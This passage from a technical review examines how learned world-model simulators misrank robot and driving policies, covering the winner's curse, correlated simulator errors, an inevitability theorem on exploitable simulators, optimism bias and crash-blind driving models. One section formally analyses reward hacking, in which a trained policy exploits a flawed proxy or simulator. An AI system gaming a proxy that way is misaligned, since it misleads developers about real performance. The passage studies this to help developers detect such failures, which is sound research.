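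A randomised trial in Switzerland gives firmer evidence of a real benefit. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic recommendations raised individual employment after three years by 4.6 points. The 2018 model-based estimate for Switzerland was 11 points, but the trial used stricter quotas and fewer predictors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For the policy used in the trial, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points among people placed in 2022 and 2023, and the measured gain was 3.9. The model also predicted a gain among people placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial found no clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which had changed the labour market. Two models trained on separate halves of the pre-pandemic records would both have missed that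 change.

### Where sample splitting works

Splitting the data works when there are finitely many options and the estimates are unbiased. In the fundraising experiment described earlier, the charity could use half of its recipients to choose the best letter, then average that letter's donations from the other half. That average is unbiased because it uses real donations rather than a model's predictions.

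More complicated policies can get the same protection if the evaluation uses real outcomes that played no part in selecting them. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) does this with importance weighting. It also notes that correcting for the winner's curse fixes only the estimate and can't improve an ineffective policy.

A developer choosing among 20 checkpoints meets the first condition because the list is finite. Scores from fresh real trials would meet the second, but scores from a learned simulator don't, however the developer divides the rollouts.

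### From single decisions to robot rollouts

Both counterexamples and the refugee simulation involve one decision and one outcome per person. Applying their results to robots is an inference, because a robot policy makes many decisions in a row.

The same problem is likely here because robot recordings, like the agency's records, cover some actions well and others hardly at all, and the simulator has to fill in the rest. Quevedo and colleagues found that their world model overestimated how well policies performed when random noise was added to their actions. They suggested that the model was more likely to predict false successes for actions outside its training data. Repeated decisions could increase the error, because one wrong frame can lead the policy into a scene that the recordings don't cover.

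However, selecting a robot or driving policy may involve far fewer options. The refugee algorithm searches over every possible assignment of 1,000 people to 43 locations, while a developer may be ranking only eight existing policies. The counterexamples are therefore more relevant to training a policy inside a simulator, or using one to search over many policies, than to comparing a few finished policies.

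### When a second simulator helps

How much a second simulator helps depends on how strongly its biases correlate with those of the first. In the earlier example of 100 policies, with unlimited rollouts, the winner scores 77.7% in the first simulator, but its real value is 68.9%. Suppose the second simulator's biases are equally large. If they are unrelated to the first's, the same policy will score 68.9% on average in the second simulator, which is correct. If the correlation is 0.8, it will average 76.0%, which would appear to confirm the inflated score.

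Choosing policies by the average of the two simulators' scores also helps less when their biases are correlated. Regret falls from 3.7 points to 2.3 if the biases are uncorrelated, but only to 3.4 if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging over an unlimited number of simulators with that correlation would still leave regret at 3.2.

Few studies have measured this correlation for robot simulators, but there is some evidence of shared errors. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran checkpoints of one policy in two different world models and in a physics simulator that stood in for reality. Both world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints. Liu and colleagues point out that demonstrations mostly show successes, so a model trained on them can be too optimistic when a policy makes mistakes. Two simulators trained on separate sets of successful demonstrations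 would both lack examples of failure. Many simulators also start from the same few video models. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several of these, including Wan and Cosmos, often produce plausible short clips but lose track of viewpoints and objects in longer ones.

Other simulators err in the opposite direction. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a world model built on Wan underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. Underrating strong policies and overrating weak ones both narrow the gap between them, so averaging two such simulators might correct the overall level of the scores without making the ranking much clearer.

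Research on other kinds of models also suggests that separate training doesn't make errors independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that similar algorithms and overlapping inputs lead to similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, some of which is unavoidable because all three forecasts are compared with the same outcome.

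A second evaluator should be wrong about different policies than the first, but it can be useful without being more accurate. A conventional physics simulator is a plausible candidate because its errors come largely from how engineers modelled friction and contact, not from gaps in the training recordings. A learned simulator trained on many failed attempts might also work. If the same model, such as GPT-4o, scores the videos from both simulators, its mistakes will affect both sets of scores.

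Disagreement between two simulators is useful even when the developer doesn't know how correlated their errors are. If their long-run scores for a policy are 16 points apart, at least one is wrong by 8 points or more, and that policy is a good candidate for real trials. Agreement is harder to interpret because both simulators could be right or have the same error.

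## When an imperfect model must misorder some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, almost any simulator error, however small, reverses the order of some pair. A developer therefore can't guarantee a correct ranking just by making the simulator more accurate. The paper also works out how large a reversal a given amount of error allows.

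### A reversed pair

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. At each step the system is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, and the reward function gives R(s, a). A transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The simulator's transition model differs from the real one, but the reward function is the same.

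The real value J of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon.

The simulator is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B with

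J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

Here Ĵ is a policy's value over unlimited simulator rollouts, so it has no sampling noise. An exploitable simulator ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but model exploitation happens in practice only if selection or training also favours the worse policy.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps hold of a cup and nothing after dropping it. It can hold the cup by the handle or the rim. In reality, the handle never slips and the rim slips with a probability of 1% per step, but the simulator swaps the two. If the effective horizon is 11 steps, the true value of always using the handle is 11 and that of always using the rim is 10, while the simulator gives 10 for the handle and 11 for the rim. The simulator therefore ranks the worse grip higher, even though its one-step predictions are off by at most one percentage point.

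### The inevitability theorem

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a simulator is always exploitable under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the policy can reach every state.
- The policy set contains an open subset. A policy here is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and an open subset includes some policy along with every policy whose probabilities differ from it only slightly.
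- Neither reality nor the simulator is trivial, meaning that neither gives all the policies the same value.
- Reality and the simulator are not equivalent, meaning that they do not order the policies identically, ties included.

The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't prevent misordering. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies as well.

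A simulator can fail to be equivalent to reality without reversing any pair of policies, if it only scores some policies as tied when one is really better. The theorem rules this out for large policy sets, so the last condition doesn't make it circular. Suppose policies A and B both have a value of 60 in the simulator, but their real values are 65 and 60. The developer can adjust B's action probabilities slightly so that its simulated value rises to 60.1. A small enough adjustment barely changes B's real value, which stays below 65, so the simulator now ranks the worse policy higher.

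The full proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ at a policy, which are the directions of change in the action probabilities that raise the real and simulated values fastest. If the gradient of J points north and the gradient of Ĵ points east, a small step north-west raises the real value and lowers the simulated value, so the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. Gradients that point in opposite directions also give a reversed pair.

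A reversal can be avoided only if the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the simulated value must then be an increasing function of the real value, so the simulator and reality order all policies identically.

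### What carries over from reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the reward developers wrote down but poorly on what they wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) holds the transition model fixed and compares two reward functions, the true one and a proxy. It calls the pair hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

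In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom doesn't reverse the order of any two of the eight possible choices of rooms. But this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also randomise. Cleaning only the attic every time earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward.

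Skalse and colleagues prove the same kind of inevitability theorem for rewards, but their proof doesn't transfer to simulators. It relies on the formula

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Changing the reward leaves these visit counts alone, so J is a linear function of the same counts under both rewards. A different transition model changes the counts themselves. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work with the values directly, and their theorem covers reward hacking as a special case.

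More encouragingly, Skalse and colleagues show that for finite sets of policies, apart from degenerate cases, every true reward has a proxy that orders the policies differently without reversing any pair. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they change order, so the reward function at the first tie serves as the proxy.

No such guarantee holds for transition models. Probabilities can't be negative, so a transition model can't be negated, and policy values don't depend on it linearly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns a reward in only one. Every transition model puts these policies in the same order, so no simulator can misorder them.

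This counterexample is harmless for a developer, because no simulator can misrank those three policies. It shows that the guarantee fails, but it doesn't show that finite shortlists are unsafe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not determine which finite sets allow a different order without a reversal. Even the guarantee for rewards establishes only that some safe proxy exists, so a developer would still need to check the one in use.

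### The simulation lemma

The maximum size of a reversal depends on how far the simulator's values can be from the real ones. The usual tool for bounding this gap is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It measures the simulator's error by δ, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step, over all states and actions.

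Imagine running a policy in reality and in the simulator side by side, from the same scene and with the random draws linked to keep them together as much as possible. At each step they stay together with a probability of at least 1 − δ. After t steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is the bound that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive. Once they separate, anything could happen. For a success rate measured after T steps, this gives

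|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

If each one-second block in an eight-second rollout counts as a step, a δ of 0.01 allows a bias of up to 7.7 percentage points, and a δ of 0.1 allows up to 57 points.

For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, write h for the effective horizon. The classical lemma bounds the error in a policy's value by h(h − 1)δ. Lobel and Parr show that this overcounts, because it lets the same probability go wrong again and again. Their bound is

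B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

When δ is 0.01 and h is 100, no policy can be worth more than 100. The classical bound is then 99, and the paper's bound, B, is 49.7. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, and the cup example, where h is 11 and B is 1, reaches B exactly.

When δ is small, both bounds grow roughly with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some training methods use simulated rollouts of fewer than ten steps. By the lemma, the best policy's simulated value can be at most B too low and the chosen policy's at most B too high, so choosing the policy with the highest simulated value leads to a regret of at most 2B.

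### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter to a developer, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if reality prefers A to B by more than ε and the simulator prefers B to A by more than ε. The biases of A and B must then differ by more than 2ε. Since neither bias can exceed B in size, this is impossible whenever B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

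H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

At any effective horizon up to H, if one policy outperforms another by more than ε in reality, the other cannot outperform it by more than ε in the simulator. This holds for every policy set, finite or infinite.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. The tolerance of 1 equals the full reward for one step, about 9% of the highest possible value. In the cup example, the reversal at 11 steps is 1 each way, exactly equal to the tolerance. At a horizon of 12, the two grips are worth 12 and 10.8, so the reversal exceeds the tolerance.

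Longer horizons require much more accurate simulators. With ε still at 1, a δ of 0.1 gives a safe horizon of only 4.2 steps. A safe horizon of 21 steps requires a δ of 0.0025, and 100 steps requires about 0.0001.

### Errors that a policy never meets

Because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, a single bad prediction can make the guarantee very weak. If a video model shows a flung cup landing upright when it would almost certainly tip over, δ is close to 1, even if the model is accurate about everything else. The safe horizon is then only about 1 + ε steps, or two steps when the tolerance ε is 1.

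δ also ignores near misses. If a video model is certain that the cup will be a millimetre from where it really ends up, the two predictions have no outcome in common and δ is 1. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show that a simulator can have this maximum error and still give every policy its exact value. They also show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of actions.

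A policy's bias depends on the simulator's errors in the situations the policy reaches. Zhu and colleagues express the difference between real and simulated value as a sum over steps. Each term is the average effect of the simulator's error on future reward, over the states and actions the policy visits in reality. Suppose the simulator gives a flung cup a 90% chance of landing upright when the real chance is 10%, and makes no other mistakes. If landing upright counts as success, a policy that flings the cup in 2% of rollouts has a bias of 1.6 percentage points, while one that flings it in 50% has a bias of 40 points, although δ is 0.8 for both.

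A model can make such an error and still have high average accuracy, as in Bastani and colleagues' counterexamples. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call matching reality everywhere "typically infeasible and unnecessary" and recommend focusing on the states that relevant policies visit.

An inaccurate simulator can still rank a finite list of policies well if the policies meet the same errors about equally often, because only differences in bias affect the ranking. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running and walking. They used a physics simulator in place of reality and a learned model that predicted physical states instead of video. The learned model ordered about 98% of pairs correctly for running and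 90% for walking.

The remaining pairs affected selection differently in the two tasks. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidates from 8 to 32, the average normalised regret from choosing the top-scoring policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 for walking. For running, it fell from about 0.001.

### From a reversed pair to a bad choice

The inevitability theorem does not establish how large the reversals are or how often they occur. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest reversals for a few examples with three states, where no policy could have a value above 10. In one example, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66. In another, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The bounds held in both cases, but they were above 8.5, which is too loose to be informative.

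The theorem also doesn't strictly cover most robot and driving policies, because their states are continuous and the policy receives only camera images and other sensor readings. Even with finitely many states, a neural network usually can't adjust its action probabilities independently in every state, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open subset. Skalse and colleagues give an example of an infinite policy set without an open subset where a proxy reward never reverses the true order of two policies. But the gradient argument still applies to small changes in a network's weights. Unless the real and simulated gradients point in the same direction, some small change will raise the policy's simulated value and lower its real value.

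Even if a reversal exists, training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would want to know. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy used for comparison. The equivalent for a simulator would be a policy that does worse in reality after training in it than before.

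A simulator can misorder some policies without training making real performance worse. Training follows the simulated gradient. If that gradient is 30 degrees from the real one, a small step still brings 87% of the real improvement of an equally long step in the best direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that small steps along the simulated gradient improve the real value whenever the error in that gradient is smaller than the gradient itself. Real performance starts to fall only when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, which becomes more likely as training moves the policy into situations where the simulator is wrong.

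## The errors learned simulators make and the policies they favour

Researchers have measured several kinds of error in current world models, and these errors favour different kinds of policy. The best documented error is that actions that fail in reality often succeed in the generated video.

### Failing actions that look successful

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this error optimism bias. They took recordings of robots completing tasks, kept the starting image, and altered the actions in six ways that should cause failure: gripping too weakly, releasing too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, oscillating on contact, tilting the wrist and overshooting on the approach. Their optimism rate is the share of altered sequences for which the model still predicts success.

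Across 12 model configurations, the optimism rate ranged from 13% to 87%. The six that take motor commands as input, as a simulator for testing policies must, had rates between 51% and 87%. Larger models weren't reliably better. DreamDojo, a robot world model, had a rate of 51% with 2 billion parameters and 87% with 14 billion. Training the smaller version further on recordings of one humanoid robot succeeding at tasks raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 14% to 92%, but also raised its optimism rate from 51% to 77%.

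The likely cause is the training data. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because the people who collect them rarely produce failures and often discard those they do. A model trained on these recordings can learn to predict what usually follows a given starting image and make little use of the action.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple proof that such data allow this shortcut. If every recording shows a firm grip followed by a rising cup, the rules "the cup rises once the gripper closes" and "the cup rises if the grip is firm" fit equally well. A recording of the same cup slipping from a weak grip would contradict the first rule. If the data contain one success and one failure from each starting scene, a model that ignores the action can do no better than give each outcome a 50% chance. The proof doesn't show that trained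 models ignore the action, since they could learn about weak grips from related scenes.

### CureWM

Xu and colleagues call a model failure-insensitive if its predictions don't distinguish actions that fail from actions that succeed. Low optimism alone doesn't rule this out, because a model that predicts failure for everything has no optimism and is equally useless. Their repair method, CureWM, works as follows:

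1. Take a successful demonstration and identify its approach, grasp, carry and place phases.
2. Keep the actions up to a chosen moment, then apply one of MiraBench's six alterations at several levels of severity.
3. Execute each altered sequence from the original starting scene, in a physics simulator or on a real robot, and record what happens.
4. Add the failures and the successes to the model's original training data, and continue training it with the same architecture and objective.

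The third step is necessary because altered actions often still work, as 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences did in the main test. MiraBench relies on basic physics to predict that its altered actions will fail, so some of the successes it counts as errors may be correct.

That test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, and Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared CureWM with a baseline that received the same number of extra training steps on the original data alone.

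The baseline predicted success for 79.6% of the 484 verified failures. It gave successful actions an average value of 0.605 and failing ones 0.602. Its AUROC, the probability that a random successful action gets a higher value than a random failing one, was 0.495, which is no better than chance. CureWM predicted success for 30.2% of the failures and raised the AUROC to 0.743, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 38.0% of successful actions, up from 31.0%. Three further training runs predicted success for more of the failures, and the average over all four runs was 38%.

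The results varied greatly by type of alteration:

| Alteration | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, CureWM | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach overshoot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| Carry slip | 0.68 | 0.70 | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| Contact oscillation | 0.52 | 0.51 | 34.5% | 37.9% |
| Insufficient grip | 0.45 | 0.86 | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Premature release | 0.57 | 0.78 | 42.1% | 42.9% |
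| Wrist tilt | 0.41 | 0.72 | 35.0% | 68.4% |

Even before the repair, the model could usually predict when an overshoot would cause a failure, but not when a weak grip would. It would therefore tend to overrate a policy that grips loosely compared with one that misses the object. After the repair, it detects weak grips well but also predicts failure for most harmless wrist tilts, so it would underrate a policy that often tilts its wrist without dropping anything.

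The choice of failures also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts, with the same number from each task. The average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's attempts. Training on the policy's failures lowered the values of both kinds of action. In another comparison, labelling every altered sequence a failure without checking cut the gap from 0.282 to 0.103.

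The repair improved the predicted values more than the generated images. On 231 of the LIBERO-Goal failures, optimism in the values fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of final images that looked more like success than failure fell from 56% to 45%. A developer who scores policies by watching the video would therefore see a smaller benefit. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, optimism was 2.5% both before and after the repair, but the model also predicted failure for 99% of successful actions.

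In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, an automatic comparison of images found that the baseline predicted outcomes resembling success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, and CureWM did so for 10 of 30. Human raters watched half of these cases and judged that none of CureWM's 15 videos showed success, compared with 8 of 15 from the model before either kind of further training. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repair improves the ranking of policies.

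### Weak responses to actions and scenes

Some models barely respond to the commanded action. Xu and colleagues altered recorded actions for a two-armed robot by freezing them, reversing their order or opening both grippers. The predicted success value changed by less than 0.01 each time. They didn't execute the altered actions, but a frozen robot is unlikely to do as well as a moving one. In a simulator like this, every policy scores about the same from a given starting scene. Imprecise policies gain the most, because precision doesn't raise a policy's score.

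Models can also respond too weakly to changes in the scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator in place of reality to find 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of seven world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

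Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. Choosing pairs with large changes makes underestimates more likely, but the errors were far too large for that to explain them fully. Depending on the model and the type of change, the errors averaged 46 to 72 points, compared with 2 points or less when Zhang and colleagues repeated the physics simulation. Underestimating these changes favours brittle policies, which work in the usual arrangement and fail when something moves.

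### Contact errors and drift

Small errors in position matter most when objects touch, and Jeon and colleagues name contact between objects as a key remaining limitation of their world model. An example from *WorldFailBench* shows how this can favour particular policies. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts in the physics simulator and failed at the first placement in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. The main error was that difficult grasps succeeded too easily in DreamDojo, which favours policies with poor grasping. Placement failures were more common there because far more attempts reached that stage. In both simulators, about half of the attempts that reached it failed there.

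The judge can also make errors. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes scored videos as successes or near-successes when the scene had hardly changed. Such scores would favour a policy that hesitates or barely moves.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors build up over a long rollout because the model is trained to predict only from real earlier frames, never from its own imperfect output. Within seconds, a bowl can turn into a blob and the robot's arm can leave its commanded path. Training the model on its own rollouts reduced these errors. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) instead added a little noise to the earlier frames during training, which helped their simulator stay stable for more than ten minutes.

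Drift probably favours policies that finish quickly, before the objects lose their shape. It should also favour policies that tolerate distorted images, because the policy chooses each action from the generated frames. These advantages may not carry over to a real robot.

### Simulators that underrate policies

Not all simulators are optimistic. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) compared real success rates on three two-armed tasks with those in their world model of the same name and in an earlier one, Ctrl-World. They used one policy checkpoint per task, and people judged both the real and the generated attempts.

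| Task | Real robot | Ctrl-World | PiL-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 24.1% | 92.5% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 4.9% | 33.3% |

Every simulated figure is too low, by an average of 63.2 points for Ctrl-World and 12.0 for PiL-World. Drift and contact errors probably explain much of this gap. The first obvious error appeared on average 42% of the way through Ctrl-World's rollouts and 70% through PiL-World's. When the task was stacking blocks, where a small error can topple the tower, it appeared at 43% even in PiL-World. PiL-World's training data included failed attempts, but the two simulators also differ in other ways, such as how they represent the robot's actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including those failures.

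The direction of a model's bias can vary between tests. Ctrl-World was also one of the two models that overestimated success in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used different tasks and policies. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias on one task by subtracting the bias measured on another.

### When a bias changes the choice

Let o be the share of a policy's real failures that the simulator scores as successes, and f the share of its real successes that the simulator scores as failures. With unlimited rollouts, the policy's score is

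J(1 − f) + (1 − J)o

and its bias is b = (1 − J)o − Jf. Optimism adds most to the scores of policies that often fail, while false alarms take most from policies that often succeed. If o and f are the same for two policies, then

difference in scores = (1 − o − f) × difference in real values

The simulator then ranks the policies correctly as long as o + f is less than 1, but it makes them look more alike than they are. In a mild example from *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world model predicted success for some failed grasps, and the best-fit line for its scores was 0.087 + 0.919J. On that line, policies with real success rates of 10% and 90% would score about 18% and 91%. Further training on alternative actions brought the line close to the true values.

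Failure insensitivity has a much larger effect. Suppose two policies have real success rates of 90% and 50%, and the simulator's verdicts on their rollouts are as accurate as Cosmos Policy's on the LIBERO-Goal sequences. With the baseline's error rates, the better policy would score 70% and the worse one 74%. With CureWM's error rates, they would score 59% and 46%, which is the correct order. However, the gap would be about a third of its true size, so detecting it would take roughly ten times as many rollouts as in a perfect simulator.

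The ranking can also be wrong when o differs between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 70% of the time and fails by missing the cup, and the simulator scores 10% of these failures as successes. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and fails by gripping loosely, and the simulator scores 80% of these failures as successes. If there are no false alarms, A scores 73% and B scores 92%.

A bias shared by all policies cancels out when they are compared, so a simulator with a large average error can still lead to a better choice than one with a small average error. Wang and colleagues found that policies scored slightly higher in their simulator than in reality on three of four tasks, but they similarly argue that a policy that does substantially better than another in the simulator is still likely to do better in reality. This is reasonable if the bias is similar for both policies, but it helps little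 in choosing between policies that score closely and fail in different ways.

### Driving models that rarely predict a crash

Driving data have the same gap as robot demonstrations. Crashes are rare on public roads, and the drivers who record the data usually brake or steer in time, so almost every dangerous situation in the logs ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures how this affects world models, using dashcam footage of 100 crashes. The researchers gave each model a single frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car took, then checked whether the generated video contained a collision.

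Half a second before the crash, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. They most often avoided one by moving the car off its given path, for example by slowing or stopping it. They also kept the other vehicle at a constant distance, changed its course or made it vanish. The researchers' own model, trained on crash videos as well as routine driving, predicted a collision in 86% of the scenes. It also predicted collisions in 8% of safe dashcam clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

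Other learned simulators may also depart from the commanded path. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave two driving models alternative actions whose outcomes were known from a conventional simulation, and neither model's predictions matched those outcomes.

These errors favour policies that keep going when they should brake. If the generated car slows down without being commanded to, the policy gets credit for braking that it never did. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a real van, the researchers used Vista and the model trained on crashes separately to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista selected braking in only 30% of cases and the crash-trained model in 100%. Before the crossing, Vista correctly selected continuing every time, while the crash-trained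 model selected unnecessary braking in 10% of cases.

The same bias makes safe and dangerous policies hard to tell apart. Suppose one policy would crash in 1% of scenes and another in 4%. At the detection and false-alarm rates from the dashcam tests, their simulated crash rates would differ by only 0.2 percentage points in Vista, compared with 2.3 points in the model trained on crashes.

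## What high correlations on a few policies say about choosing among many

Despite these errors, several research groups have found that learned simulators rank policies almost exactly as real trials do. This is possible because an error of a few points rarely changes the order of policies that differ by 20 points. But it can easily reorder policies that differ by three, and differences that small are common when developers compare checkpoints or hyperparameters.

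### The main validations

Researchers usually report the correlation, r, between simulator scores and real success rates. The correlation is 1 if the policies' results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. A rank correlation measures how closely the simulator's ranking of the policies matches their real ranking.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* validated its simulator with eight checkpoints and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The researchers varied the objects, background and wording of the instructions to get 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and tested these both in the simulator and on real robots. These tests and further ones in altered scenes took more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the checkpoints accurately, and its scores rose roughly in line with real success.

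Jeon and colleagues tested their world model, RoboWorld, on eight public policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot trials. They started the simulated rollouts from the first images of real RoboArena episodes. The results had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar r of 0.983 for six RoboArena policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. Its world model received each policy's actions in advance, so errors in the generated images couldn't affect what the policy did next.

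Two other validations used a physics simulator in place of reality. *PrimeSim* tested eight policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, running each from the same 300 starting scenes in the learned and physics simulators. Its learned simulator ranked all eight correctly, with an r of 0.99, and no score was off by more than 7.0 points. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show how well the model would stand in for a physical robot. Quevedo and colleagues found that their world model, WorldGym, preserved the order of a policy and its noisy copies despite the large overestimates described earlier.

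### The same error among similar policies

The normal model from earlier shows how r depends on the range of policies tested. With unlimited rollouts, and biases unrelated to the real values,

r = σ_J / √(σ_J² + σ_b²)

where σ_J is the standard deviation of the real success rates and σ_b that of the biases. Rearranging gives σ_b = σ_J √(1/r² − 1). If r is 0.95 and the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, σ_b is about 6.6 points.

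Suppose a developer uses this simulator on 20 checkpoints whose real success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If σ_b is still 6.6 points, r falls to 3/√(3² + 6.6²), or about 0.4. The simulator is as accurate as before, but the differences between policies are much smaller. It would correctly order two policies that differ by 20 points 98% of the time, but two that differ by 3 points only 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

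The table repeats the calculation for other values of r. The last two columns are for choosing the top scorer among the 20 similar checkpoints.

| r, policies 20 points apart (standard deviation) | Bias, σ_b | r, policies 3 points apart (standard deviation) | Regret | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.7 | 0.30 | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| 0.95 | 6.6 | 0.42 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.72 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

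In the middle row, the winner scores 13.5 points above the average checkpoint but is really only 2.3 points better, while the best checkpoint is 5.6 points better.

These figures apply if the bias varies as much among similar checkpoints as among very different policies. It may well vary less, because checkpoints from one training run tend to fail in similar ways. If σ_b dropped to 2 points, r would be 0.83. A developer can't use a correlation measured on very different policies to tell which case applies.

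Measuring the correlation on only a few policies adds uncertainty. If Jeon and colleagues' eight policies were a random sample from a larger, normally distributed population, the 95% confidence interval for their r of 0.989 would run from about 0.94 to 0.998. If real success had a standard deviation of 20 points, the bias would be 3.0 points at r = 0.989 and 7.3 points at the lower end of the interval.

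In the Veo validation, five checkpoints had a narrow range of success rates with unfamiliar objects, all of them low, and the simulator's scores distinguished them less reliably. The scores tracked real success better when the change was a new background or a distracting object.

Validating a simulator on similar policies takes many real trials because the real success rates must also be measured precisely. Near 50% success, measuring a 3-point difference with a standard error of 1.5 points takes about 2,200 independent trials of each policy. At the pace Sandhu and colleagues measured for manual testing, those trials would take 150 hours of robot time per policy. With only 80 trials, the standard error of a single success rate is 5.6 points.

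### Errors at the top of the ranking

Correlation gives the same weight to errors throughout the ranking, but a developer choosing one policy mostly cares about the top. *PrimeSim* illustrates the difference with the world model, mentioned earlier, that underrated strong policies. Its correlation with the physics simulator was 0.91 across the eight policies, but it made its largest errors on the strongest three:

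| Success in the physics simulator | Underestimate | World-model score |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 | 66.7% |

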